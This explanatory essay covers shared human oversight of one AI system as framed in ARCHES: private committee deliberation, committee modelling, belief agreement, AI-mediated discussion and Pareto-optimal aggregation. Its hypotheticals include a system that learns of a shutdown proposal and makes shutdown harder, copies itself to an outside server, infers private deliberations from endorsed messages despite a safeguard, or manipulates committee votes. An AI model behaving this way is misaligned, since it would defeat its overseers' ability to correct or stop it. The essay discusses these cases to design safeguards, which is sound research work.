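# Multi/Single Delegation in ARCHES: How Several People Can Jointly Oversee One Powerful AI System

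## What is multi/single delegation, and why would people share one AI system?

In multi/single delegation, several people or institutions hand work to one AI system and oversee it together. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe it as one of four basic relations between humans and AI systems. Andrew Critch was then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger was at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. They examined how technical AI research could lower the risk of human extinction. For each of 29 research directions, they looked for existing work to build on and considered what harm the research might do. They did not try to prove that extinction is likely or to rank the directions. On his website, Critch calls *ARCHES* "very far from an authoritative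 or final statement" on the subject.

### The basic terms

Critch and Krueger are concerned about what they call prepotent AI. Deploying such a system would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and no group of living humans could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. A system can be prepotent without being superintelligent. A virus can kill a much cleverer animal if it copies itself faster than the immune system can respond. An AI system might become prepotent through one strong ability, such as copying itself, doing science and engineering without human help, or persuading nations to hand over their resources. Humans also survive only within a narrow range of air, temperature and food, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Critch and Krueger therefore think a prepotent system would most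 likely make the planet unlivable for humans unless people took great care to prevent it.

ARCHES describes the relation between humans and AI as delegation, and classifies cases by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems. Single/single delegation means one person with one system, single/multi means one person with several, multi/single means several people sharing one system, and multi/multi means several people with several systems. An institution can count as one person if it is united enough, though ARCHES leaves open how united that is. A company with one AI system can therefore move from single/single to multi/single delegation if its directors fall out.

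According to ARCHES, successful delegation depends on three human abilities. Suppose four electricity companies form a committee to run one AI system that routes power across their region. *Comprehension* is the members' ability to understand how the system works and what it will do, such as which district it would cut off first in a shortage. *Instruction* is their ability to tell it what to do, such as how far to favour hospitals over factories. *Control* is their ability to keep or regain command when comprehension and instruction fail, perhaps by switching the system off and routing the power by hand. A single company would also need these abilities, but four companies may disagree about how much power factories should get or who is entitled to switch the system off.

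Critch and Krueger list five research directions for this case:

- **Direction 21, privacy for operating committees:** letting overseers discuss the system without the system learning what they said, or acting on it if it does.
- **Direction 22, modelling committee deliberation:** enabling the system to work out what a committee would decide if it talked for longer.
- **Direction 23, moderating disagreements of belief:** helping overseers settle disputes about facts.
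- **Direction 24, resolving planning disagreements:** finding plans that everyone can accept while their beliefs or values still differ.
- **Direction 25, shareable execution control:** giving each stakeholder command over some part of the system's operation.

Direction 21 concerns comprehension, Directions 22 to 24 concern instruction, and Direction 25 concerns control. Comprehension has only one direction because most tools that help one person understand a system will also help a committee.

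### Why one stakeholder becomes several

Most technical research on catastrophic risk as of 2020 dealt with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger think a powerful system would soon involve more people, for two reasons. Outsiders would see how much the system could do and would want to own it or have a say in it. The creators might also split. A team that doubts it will succeed, or does not yet understand how its system will behave, has little reason to decide beforehand what to do with it. Once the system works, the stakes rise, and people who had acted as one party may find that they want different things.

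Similar pressures increase the number of systems. The creators can make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger's *multiplicity thesis* is that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for others to share control of it, for someone to replicate it, or both.

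This argument is fairly modest and rests on incentives, without cases or data to support it. Outsiders may want a share of the system, but the owner doesn't have to grant one. The pressure to share also weakens as systems become easier to copy, because someone who can buy or build a comparable system has less reason to seek a share in controlling the original.

### What sharing could achieve, and how it could go wrong

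Critch and Krueger set four objectives for research on systems with several stakeholders. The broadest is to *facilitate collaborative governance*, in which the parties exchange reliable information and commitments. Institutions might want this to have the system represent their different views fairly, or to pool what they know. A joint body also gives more weight to goals that all its members share, such as survival.

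The next objective is to *avoid races by sharing control*. If only one party can command a powerful system, teams have a strong reason to be first and will take risks to get there. A team that expects a say in its rival's system has less to lose by coming second. Designers could help by building systems that accept the beliefs and values of several users as inputs. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that companies may find it hard to share control this way without breaking antitrust law.

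They also want to *reduce idiosyncratic risk-taking*. Two groups might each be willing to endanger the public for the sake of their own cause, even though a disaster would hurt both. If they oversee one system together, both have reason to argue for public safety, but only one has reason to argue for each cause. Whether this reduces risk depends on the committee's rules. It should if either group can block the other's risky plan, but if they can make deals, each may accept the other's plan in return for approval of its own.

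The last objective concerns *existential safety systems*, by which Critch and Krueger mean organisations of people, automated tools or both that exist mainly to protect the public from extinction-scale dangers. Such a system might monitor the world's factories for the capacity to make a destructive technology, warn of coming conflicts between great powers, or send shutdown commands to other machines. Whoever held it could misuse it badly, so states would insist that a geopolitically diverse body govern it, and if they could not agree on one, the system might never be built. Of the four objectives, this one makes the best case for a single shared system, because giving every state its own copy would do little to ease each state's worry about what the others would do with theirs.

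Collaboration also creates risks, and Critch and Krueger name four. *Fragility* means that institutions which depend on one another can fail together. *Interference* means that their operations become entangled and produce unexpected errors. *Collusion* gives the partners too much power over everyone else. *Groupthink* shifts members' beliefs towards the prevailing view. A joint committee might correct groupthink inside each institution by bringing in outsiders, or might recreate it on a larger scale once the members see themselves as one group. Responsibility can also become diffuse, with each party assuming that another is dealing with a danger they all know about. The historical evidence is mixed. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually fail catastrophically, while other researchers have studied aircraft carriers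 and air traffic control services that ran hazardous operations for long periods with very few accidents. Critch and Krueger do not claim to know when joint governance is safer than separate governance.

Such a committee also has to decide what to aim at. AI researchers usually call a system *aligned* when it behaves well by the values of some person or group, but a committee whose members have different values cannot easily say whose values those should be. Critch and Krueger find it easier to start by defining *misaligned*. Nearly everyone agrees that a world in which humans cannot survive would be a bad outcome, and there are probably many other outcomes that nearly everyone considers worse than the present. People can therefore agree on what "misaligned" means without first agreeing on "aligned", and Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI misaligned if it would make the world unsurvivable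 for humans. Similarly, the four electricity companies may never agree on the ideal division of power, but all of them would count a blackout of the whole region as a failure. This is a minimal standard, because a system could avoid every outcome that all its stakeholders dread and still treat one of them very badly.

### Does this need technical work in advance?

Someone might accept all of this and still see no reason for computer scientists to work on it now, because they expect people with powerful and obedient AI systems to find non-technical ways to coordinate their use. Critch and Krueger describe this optimistic view. People have coordinated this way before. Governments agreed in 1987 to ban CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. The engineers who maintain the internet's basic protocols have worked together without a formal hierarchy.

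The pessimistic view also has precedents. On 6 May 2010 the trading algorithms of competing firms sent the US stock market into a "flash crash". In the First World War commanders met machine guns and mustard gas with outdated tactics. Critch and Krueger also imagine that in ten years half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase, and many powerful single/single systems arriving at once could have a similar effect. The precedents on both sides are few and hard to compare. The ozone agreement suggests that a good deal depends on how fast the harm builds up, because a delay of 14 years is tolerable only when it does so slowly.

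Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view will prove right. Their value judgement is that it is wise to think through the technical problems before people need the answers in an unstable world, and that pessimistic predictions are most useful when they lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. They make this judgement about multi/multi delegation, so it supports preparing for many stakeholders in general but gives no particular support to having them share one system.

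Later that year, Critch (2020) argued more sharply in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion site. He claimed that contributions to alignment research, which mostly concerns one person and one system, are generally unhelpful to existential safety. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, objected in the comments. He wrote that if single/single alignment works, there are already two ways to handle cases with more people or systems. People can keep forming firms and governments, which will then use AI aligned by the same techniques. AI systems that each represent one person can also deal with one another in markets or democracies. Christiano agreed that serious problems would remain. He thought much of the remedy was to improve institutions, which computer scientists may not be the best people to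 do, and he asked which risks technical research would reduce.

Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power does not automatically make society healthier, and might speed it towards a destructive outcome. In his view, an AI system has to fit into society as well as serve its user, so it should be transparent, and other people should be able to see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he expects people to fight over what the system is doing and whom it favours, raising the risk of extinction. He assigned the largest share of his own probability of catastrophe to causes other than a system at odds with its users or creators.

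This answers part of Christiano's question by identifying a kind of conflict that better design might prevent. It does not show that such conflict is more dangerous than the failures alignment researchers work on, and Critch's probabilities are a personal judgement. Critch and Christiano disagree about whether engineers must build this social fitness into AI systems from the start, or whether users and institutions that command obedient systems will bring it about themselves.

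Critch's forecast also weakens the case for studying one shared system. In the same post, he expected developers who could build powerful, alignable AI to spread it fairly broadly. He reasoned that selling it brings in money and information and lets society learn that the technology exists and adjust to it, while hoarding it looks antisocial. He also thought political elites would be happier if technical elites shared what they had. He said he might be wrong, and welcomed research on the case where few people control the technology. The Future of Life Institute, introducing its 2020 interview with him, reports that he thought existential risk was most likely to come from the side effects of many AI systems and stakeholders competing with one another. If his forecast is right, most people will have their own systems, and multi/multi delegation will be the normal case. But Critch also thought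 that events would move too fast for humans to monitor, and that society would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. People would have to share those supervising algorithms, which would answer to a great many of them at once, so he wanted more research on computational methods for group decision-making.

### One agent for everyone, or one agent each?

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a small version of this choice in *Worse Together*. They wrote 77 scenarios in four simulated environments where several users want things from one limited resource, and ran up to five AI models in each environment. In the multi/single arrangement, one agent, the coordinator, received every user's request and acted for all of them. In the other, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The table gives Claude Opus 5's scores, except in the last row,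 which reports a result that held for every model tested.

| What the users shared | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, against the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged work, against the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
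| A group food order or trip booking | One user's explicit request honoured | About twice the teams' rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

The reasons differed by environment. In the computing task, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than the budget could cover, and many agents in large teams never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues think that no agent took responsibility for deciding whose jobs came first. In the clinic, some agent usually knew that a patient's case was urgent, but Opus 5's agents often booked a later day instead of moving the routine appointment. In the group orders, the request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed the order before the message arrived.

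Simple remedies helped the teams a lot. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information that came through other callers, and to book before ending the call. The score of Opus 5's teams then rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator had worked without the extra instructions, so the result doesn't show that teams are better when both get the same help, but it does show that the teams could make up their original deficit. In the computing task, the researchers added an agent that had no jobs of its own and instead led the others and ranked jobs by value. With this agent, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

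These results give some support to both Christiano and Critch. Institutions have always relied on tools like standing procedures and team leaders, as Christiano would expect. In the group orders, however, putting one agent in sole charge of checkout helped barely more than rerunning the failed attempts. Changing the software so that an agent couldn't check out while it had unread messages worked better. With that change, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded, compared with 46% on a plain rerun. Here the structure of the system mattered, much as Critch had argued, and someone had to engineer it. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that systems that arise on their own may have no leader to appoint.

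The experiments show that agents that competently serve their own users can leave the group worse off than a single agent that sees every request, even when nobody is malicious. That is the one narrow point they support about powerful systems, and they leave out most of what would make sharing such a system hard. In the computing and code tasks, the researchers set the value of each job in advance, so nobody had to argue about whose values should count. Users in the computing task described their deadlines and the consequences of missing them, but could not lobby the coordinator or deceive it about the facts. The coordinator was an ordinary model on a short task, with no power to resist its users and nothing to gain from favouring one of them. No user who disliked its ranking could leave and build a rival system, which is the threat that makes sharing control worth considering.

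## How can a committee deliberate about an AI system, and with its help?

Overseers have to discuss the system they oversee, and sometimes whether to switch it off. Direction 21 concerns keeping those discussions private from the system. Critch and Krueger imagine a committee member who begins to suspect that the system is misaligned. If she proposes a shutdown and wins the vote, the danger may end, but if she loses and the system learns of her proposal, it might make a later shutdown more difficult. A member who expects to lose may therefore say nothing. Several members could each keep quiet for this reason and never learn that together they had enough votes to shut the system down.

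### Keeping deliberation private

Locked rooms and encryption are the obvious ways to keep a committee's deliberations private from an AI system, but a capable system might still work out what the members said. Critch and Krueger suggest two further defences, which are possible because AI designers, unlike cryptographers, build the potential eavesdropper themselves. Engineers could inspect the system for signs that it is deducing private information and, if they find any, restore an earlier version that knows less. They could also design the system to ignore private deliberations even when it has seen them.

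For that they borrow from research on fairness in machine learning, where programmers try to stop a decision about a loan, say, from depending on the applicant's race. Here the private discussion takes the place of race. It may affect the system's behaviour only through the message that the committee finally endorses. Let D be the private discussion, M the endorsed message and A the system's action. The requirement is then

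P(A | M, D) = P(A | M)

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Once you know M, learning D tells you nothing more about A.

Suppose the four electricity companies meet in March and again in April, and both times send their system the same message to carry on as before. In March, one company proposes a shutdown and loses the vote three to one. In April, nobody raises the subject. Recordings of both meetings leak to the system. If the system has a 2% chance of copying itself to an outside server after the April meeting, the rule requires the same 2% chance after the March meeting. The rule forbids only a difference between the two probabilities, so the companies would need other safeguards against a system that copies itself whatever they say.

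The comparison also has to hold other things equal. If a damaged power line prompted the March proposal, the system should route power differently in March because of the damage. The condition must allow for whatever the system may legitimately observe, and Critch and Krueger point to causal models of discrimination as a way to separate permitted influences from forbidden ones. A harder problem is that the frightened committee member suspects the system is misaligned, and if she is right, it may also have failed to learn to ignore her. Engineers could run copies of the system on both recordings and compare how the copies behave, though this might miss a rare reaction.

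Critch and Krueger point out that if the system never acts on leaked information, its overseers may come to believe there are no leaks. If a malfunction or an attacker later disables this safeguard, the system will have a store of private information to act on. Critch and Krueger therefore want the safeguard used only in addition to ordinary security.

### Predicting what the committee would decide

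Direction 22, by contrast, considers how a system could fill in the many details that a committee's instructions leave out. It could save members time by inferring what they would have decided in a much longer meeting. This may require information about whose opinion carries most weight, which risks the members would accept on closer inspection, and what would happen if one of them threatened to leave and build a rival system.

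Critch and Krueger propose modelling a committee in three steps. Researchers assume that the members behave like the agents in an existing multi-agent model, fit the model's parameters to the members' observed behaviour, and use the fitted model to predict the committee's future decisions. Researchers also have to choose the simulated members' goals. If the real members have very similar goals, a model of teammates with a shared goal may be enough. Otherwise the model has to represent a negotiation, and in 2020 Critch and Krueger found little formal work on spoken negotiation among more than two parties.

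Language models have since made such simulations much easier to build. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its agents read economic indicators and reports, debated the options and voted. The best version correctly predicted 93.75% of decisions in 2023 and 2024, or 15 out of 16 based on the committee's eight scheduled meetings a year. Guessing "no change" every time would have got nine right. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating the same committee as a single decision-maker, and gives each simulated member hidden beliefs. The agents see one another's decisions and revise their own over several rounds, which is closer to modelling deliberation.

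Interest-rate decisions are a favourable case for modelling a committee. The members give speeches, the committee publishes minutes, and it chooses from a handful of options on a fixed timetable. A language model's training data may also include the outcomes. If a committee overseeing an AI system kept its discussions private, researchers would have far less data to fit a model to. Such a committee might also debate a shutdown only once in ten years.

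A good model also undermines privacy without any leak. Suppose that one meeting in ten of the electricity companies includes a shutdown proposal. After 60% of those meetings, but only 5% of the others, the companies ask the system for weekly reports. A system that knows these figures and receives such a request can apply Bayes' rule:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

The system now estimates that a shutdown proposal is more likely than not. The conditional independence safeguard doesn't prevent the system from acting on this estimate, because the system computed it from the endorsed message alone. The companies could reveal less by choosing their messages from a short standard list, but the system would then also learn less about what they want.

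Critch and Krueger also worry about manipulation, because a model that predicts how members respond to arguments could also find the argument, or the moment, most likely to produce a particular vote. They suggest that modelling only how a committee accepts and rejects risks might be simpler than modelling all its deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) instead uses AI representatives that deliberate in people's place. Its stated reason is that even with the fastest AI mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. For a committee of overseers, though, that effort is a large part of the oversight.

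### When should reasonable people agree?

Direction 23 concerns disputes about facts. Critch and Krueger give the example of two AI teams that each believe their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. If a trusted third party could help them agree on who would probably win a race, they might merge and give the likely winner slightly more influence.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, such disputes can't last. Two people must start from the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule on whatever each of them learns. Their current probabilities must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. It must also be common knowledge that both reason this way. Their probabilities are then equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other has seen, because each person's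 probability is evidence for the other.

The theorem leaves open how they reach this state. One way is to take turns announcing their estimates, revising them after each announcement. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, bounded how long this takes. Suppose they will accept a probability δ, under their shared prior, that their estimates still differ by more than ε. They then need at most 1/(δε²) announcements, however much each person knows. The proof tracks the average square of their estimates. While they still disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, every announcement raises this average by more than δε². Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average can never exceed 1, which limits the number of such announcements to 1/(δε²).

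Agreement to within 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1), with a 10% chance of failure (δ = 0.1), takes at most 1,000 announcements. Critch and Krueger give the bound as 1/ε² bits, which leaves out δ. The omission is harmless if δ is fixed, but cutting δ from 10% to 1% makes the bound ten times larger. Their version also counts bits rather than announcements, and announcing an exact probability may take many bits. Aaronson gives a version with two-bit messages whose bound has the same form, but his proof allows up to 3,072 times as many messages, and he did not try to reduce that constant. For N people, the bound is proportional to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one member to another. If members speak only through a chair, d is two instead of one, and the bound is four times as large.

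In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050 and Alice gives them 90%. If both met Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but people who disagree rarely expect this. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that whatever makes it hard for people to share their data can also make it hard to establish their honest estimates as common knowledge. Aaronson found that the need for long conversations was not the main obstacle to agreement, and instead blamed the assumption that people share a common prior. He gives the example of five-year-olds at Sunday school, who are not updating a shared prior over possible religions.

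Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* limits how far people can knowingly disagree when they have no common prior. For two people, it takes the set of priors that could have produced each person's present beliefs and measures how close the two sets come to each other. If this "prior distance" is 0.1, their commonly known probabilities for an event can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Measured over all the situations that might arise, the distance never grows as people learn to tell more of those situations apart. Hellman stresses that the priors people actually started with may not matter, although Critch and Krueger describe the result as a bound based on how far apart those priors were. In Hellman's example, two people start with different priors but cannot knowingly disagree, because after learning more they hold beliefs that a single shared prior could have produced.

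People with almost identical priors can also disagree sharply after seeing the same evidence. For example, two engineers, Alice and Bob, are each 99.9% sure that an alarm won't sound. Of the remaining 0.1%, Alice assigns 0.09% to a real fault and 0.01% to a false alarm, and Bob does the opposite. When the alarm sounds, Alice is 90% sure of a fault and Bob is 10% sure. Their prior distance is 0.8 when measured only over what is still possible once the alarm has sounded, which equals the size of their disagreement. Hellman's result doesn't rule this out, because it covers all the situations taken together, including the much more likely one in which the alarm stays silent. Overseers of a new and powerful system may often be in this position, because the situations that matter most are ones they had all thought unlikely.

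### Why experts still disagree

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) about threats to humanity. The organisers gave participants four months for discussion and an incentive to make their strongest case, but neither group changed the other's views much.

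The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, chosen because they disagreed strongly. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and trying to identify events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

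Inattention doesn't explain the disagreement well, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well. The dispute wasn't mainly about the next few years either, because the answer to one of the best test questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The groups seemed to start from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. This looks much like a difference in priors, although 22 people selected for disagreeing can't show how common such deadlocks are.

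People who disagree do better when they can run a test. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues worked with two camps of psychologists who disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. The camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the experiments themselves may explain most of the convergence. Data also don't always produce agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. An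 oversight committee might therefore gain more from an assistant that helps it test a disagreement than from one that keeps the discussion going.

### AI as mediator

The best-known attempt to automate mediation is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, each participant first writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model then drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. Another predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it. This is a modest form of Direction 22, since the machine predicts participants'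 preferences but not how discussion would change them.

*Lessons learned using AI can help groups find common ground*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that British participants in trials preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. Groups were also less divided afterwards. But the researchers measured whether people endorsed a statement, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original design set aside the quality of the information behind it. A committee that wrongly believed its AI system was safe could therefore get a clear statement, endorsed by its members, that the system was safe. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also reports an objection from the scholar Volpe, who notes that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

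Later trials put AI facilitators into live discussions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports on 879 people who discussed, in groups of three and for five minutes at a time, how to divide real donations among charities. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having them, mostly because the discussion felt more inclusive. Transcripts showed that participation was no more equal with facilitators than without them. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which these shifts occurred.

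There is no correct charity budget, so that trial couldn't test whether facilitation brings groups closer to the truth. Critch and Krueger fear that a service which pushes too hard for agreement will produce groupthink, and even ideal reasoners can agree too soon. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and want to know whether the two coins match. Each sees only one coin, so each puts the probability of a match at 50%. They agree at once, as Aumann's theorem requires, and repeating their estimates would never tell them whether the coins match, although comparing their results would.

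Neyman, in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), proved that agreement does bring accuracy under a condition called "rectangle substitutes". Roughly, each person's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other's. The coins violate this, since each is useless without the other. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that the condition holds only in problems that people could solve with a limited amount of communication anyway. In harder problems, the value of a decision reached by this kind of agreement can fall exponentially as the amount of communication needed grows.

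Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested groups on a problem of this sort. Three people had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each knew some facts that the others didn't, and each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate. The AI facilitator, which did not have the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a consensus seemed to be forming too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without the facilitator and in 26 of 46 with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

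Some of that gain may come from agreement alone, since a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the facilitated groups were unanimous much more often. But when the facilitator wrote to the whole group, members revealed more of the private facts about the best candidate (an average of 2.3, compared with 1.7), so better information sharing probably contributed too. The combination of agreement and information sharing suits an oversight committee, where one member may have seen a warning sign that means little until someone else mentions another.

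The facilitator read every message, which would be a problem if the electricity companies used the system they oversee to run their meetings. The system might prompt the quiet member who was wondering about a shutdown, and would then know what she was thinking. The shifts in the charity trial came from facilitators with no stake in the outcome, but this system would be guiding a vote on its own future. The companies would do better with a separate mediator that shared no data with the system and didn't reveal one member's confidences to the others. If their beliefs still differed, they would need a plan that both sides could accept for different reasons.

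## How can one system serve people who want and believe different things?

Direction 24 concerns finding plans of this kind. Critch and Krueger compare this to the task of a chief executive whose directors cannot agree on the company's priorities. She may keep the company running by devising a plan that partly meets each director's concerns, even if nobody changes their mind. An AI system could do something similar for its overseers, but its designers would have to decide how much each person's wishes and beliefs should count.

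### When people agree on the facts

A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan is better for one stakeholder without being worse for another. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 describes such plans for people who share the same beliefs but want different things. Give each person a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much that person values it. A Pareto-optimal plan then maximises the expected value of a weighted sum with fixed weights:

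w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Suppose two electricity companies can choose among three plans for a shortage. The first plan is worth 10 to the first company and 0 to the second, the second plan is worth 7 to each, and the third is worth 0 to the first company and 10 to the second. If the companies' values are weighted equally, the second plan, a compromise, scores highest, with 7 against 5 for each of the others. If the first company has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the first plan scores highest, with 8 against 7 for the compromise.

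The theorem doesn't say which weights to use. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal, though two nations are unlikely to agree to it. Utilities also have no natural unit, so doubling all of a company's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight. The companies would have to bargain over the weights, and each would compare the offer with what it could get on its own.

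### When people disagree on the facts

Fixed weights stop working when the stakeholders hold different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows why with an example about a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide the cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

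If they tell the robot to split the cake, each gets 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this bet. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet, because with roughly equal weights it splits the cake whatever the colour, and with very unequal weights it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

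Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal system must instead choose each action to maximise

w₁ × P₁(o | a) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o | a) × E₂[U₂]

Here o is everything the system has observed so far and a is everything it has done. P₁(o | a) is the probability the first stakeholder's prior gave to those observations, given those actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility the first stakeholder would expect from the next action, using their own beliefs. The system therefore uses each person's own beliefs to judge what serves their interests, and multiplies each person's weight by how well they predicted its observations.

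Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. The robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, which gives 0.45 and 0.05. It then rescales these to add up to 1, so the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

| What the robot does with a red cake | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
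| Gives it all to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Splits it | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gives it all to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

With the new weights, Alice gets the whole cake. If the cake had been green, Bob would have got it. The bet is the same for any starting weight for Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82.

The proof treats the weights as probabilities, as if a hidden coin flip had put the robot in one of two worlds. In one, Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility counts, and in the other the same is true of Bob. A policy is Pareto-optimal for the pair if, for some bias of the coin, it is the best policy for a robot in this position. As observations come in, Bayes' rule shifts the odds towards the world of whoever forecasts better, so that person's beliefs and utility both gain weight. This shift follows from the requirement that the plan include every bet both people would welcome,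 and doesn't depend on assuming that good forecasters deserve more. When the two have the same beliefs, their weights never change, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

These shifts compound. Suppose two of the electricity companies start with equal weights, and each day the first gives a 60% probability to the demand outcome that then occurs, while the second gives it 50%. After 30 days the first company's weight is about 237 times the second's. The second company's forecasts were only slightly worse, but it has lost almost all its influence, even over questions unrelated to demand.

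The losing party would have agreed to this willingly, because each party expects to gain influence. In the cake example, Alice and Bob each expect their weight to rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.82. After the bets are settled, the loser may want to leave. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the principals (the stakeholders) still uphold them afterward. Their model leaves out anything the principals might do to the system after its creation, so it can't show what happens if a loser has the right to withdraw.

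Bets about catastrophe raise another difficulty. Suppose one overseer thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the system will cause human extinction, and another puts it at 0.1%. If they start with equal weights, ten years without extinction will reduce the first overseer's weight to about 26%. If she turns out to be right, nobody will be left to benefit from her extra weight. She could demand a higher starting weight as compensation, but her influence would still shrink with every year that passed without extinction.

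### Is unanimous agreement enough?

The cake bet looks worse to an outsider than splitting the cake. The bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, whatever the cake's colour, while splitting it gives them a total of 40. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because they disagree about the colour, and their estimates can't both be accurate.

People sometimes share a preference but hold it for conflicting reasons. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that such agreement gives an outside observer no reason to share the preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. Both prefer to fight only if each believes his chance of winning is above five in six,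 so their beliefs conflict.

They propose that society be required to respect a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that society's utility function must then be a weighted combination of its members' utility functions, and its beliefs a weighted combination of their beliefs. A robot that gave Alice's and Bob's beliefs equal weight would put the chance of a red cake at 50%. If it also weighted their utilities equally, it would split the cake.

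Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a different test. A change passes only if everyone prefers it and there is a single set of beliefs under which everyone would gain from it. The cake bet fails because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above two-thirds and Bob gains only if it is below one-third.

These objections concern what an outside observer should endorse. Critch and Russell want to know what would persuade rivals to share a system instead of racing to build their own, so the rivals' own expectations matter. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, under which a decision is legitimate because the people made it. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not a fatal one. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify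 the duel, not that the duel should be forbidden.

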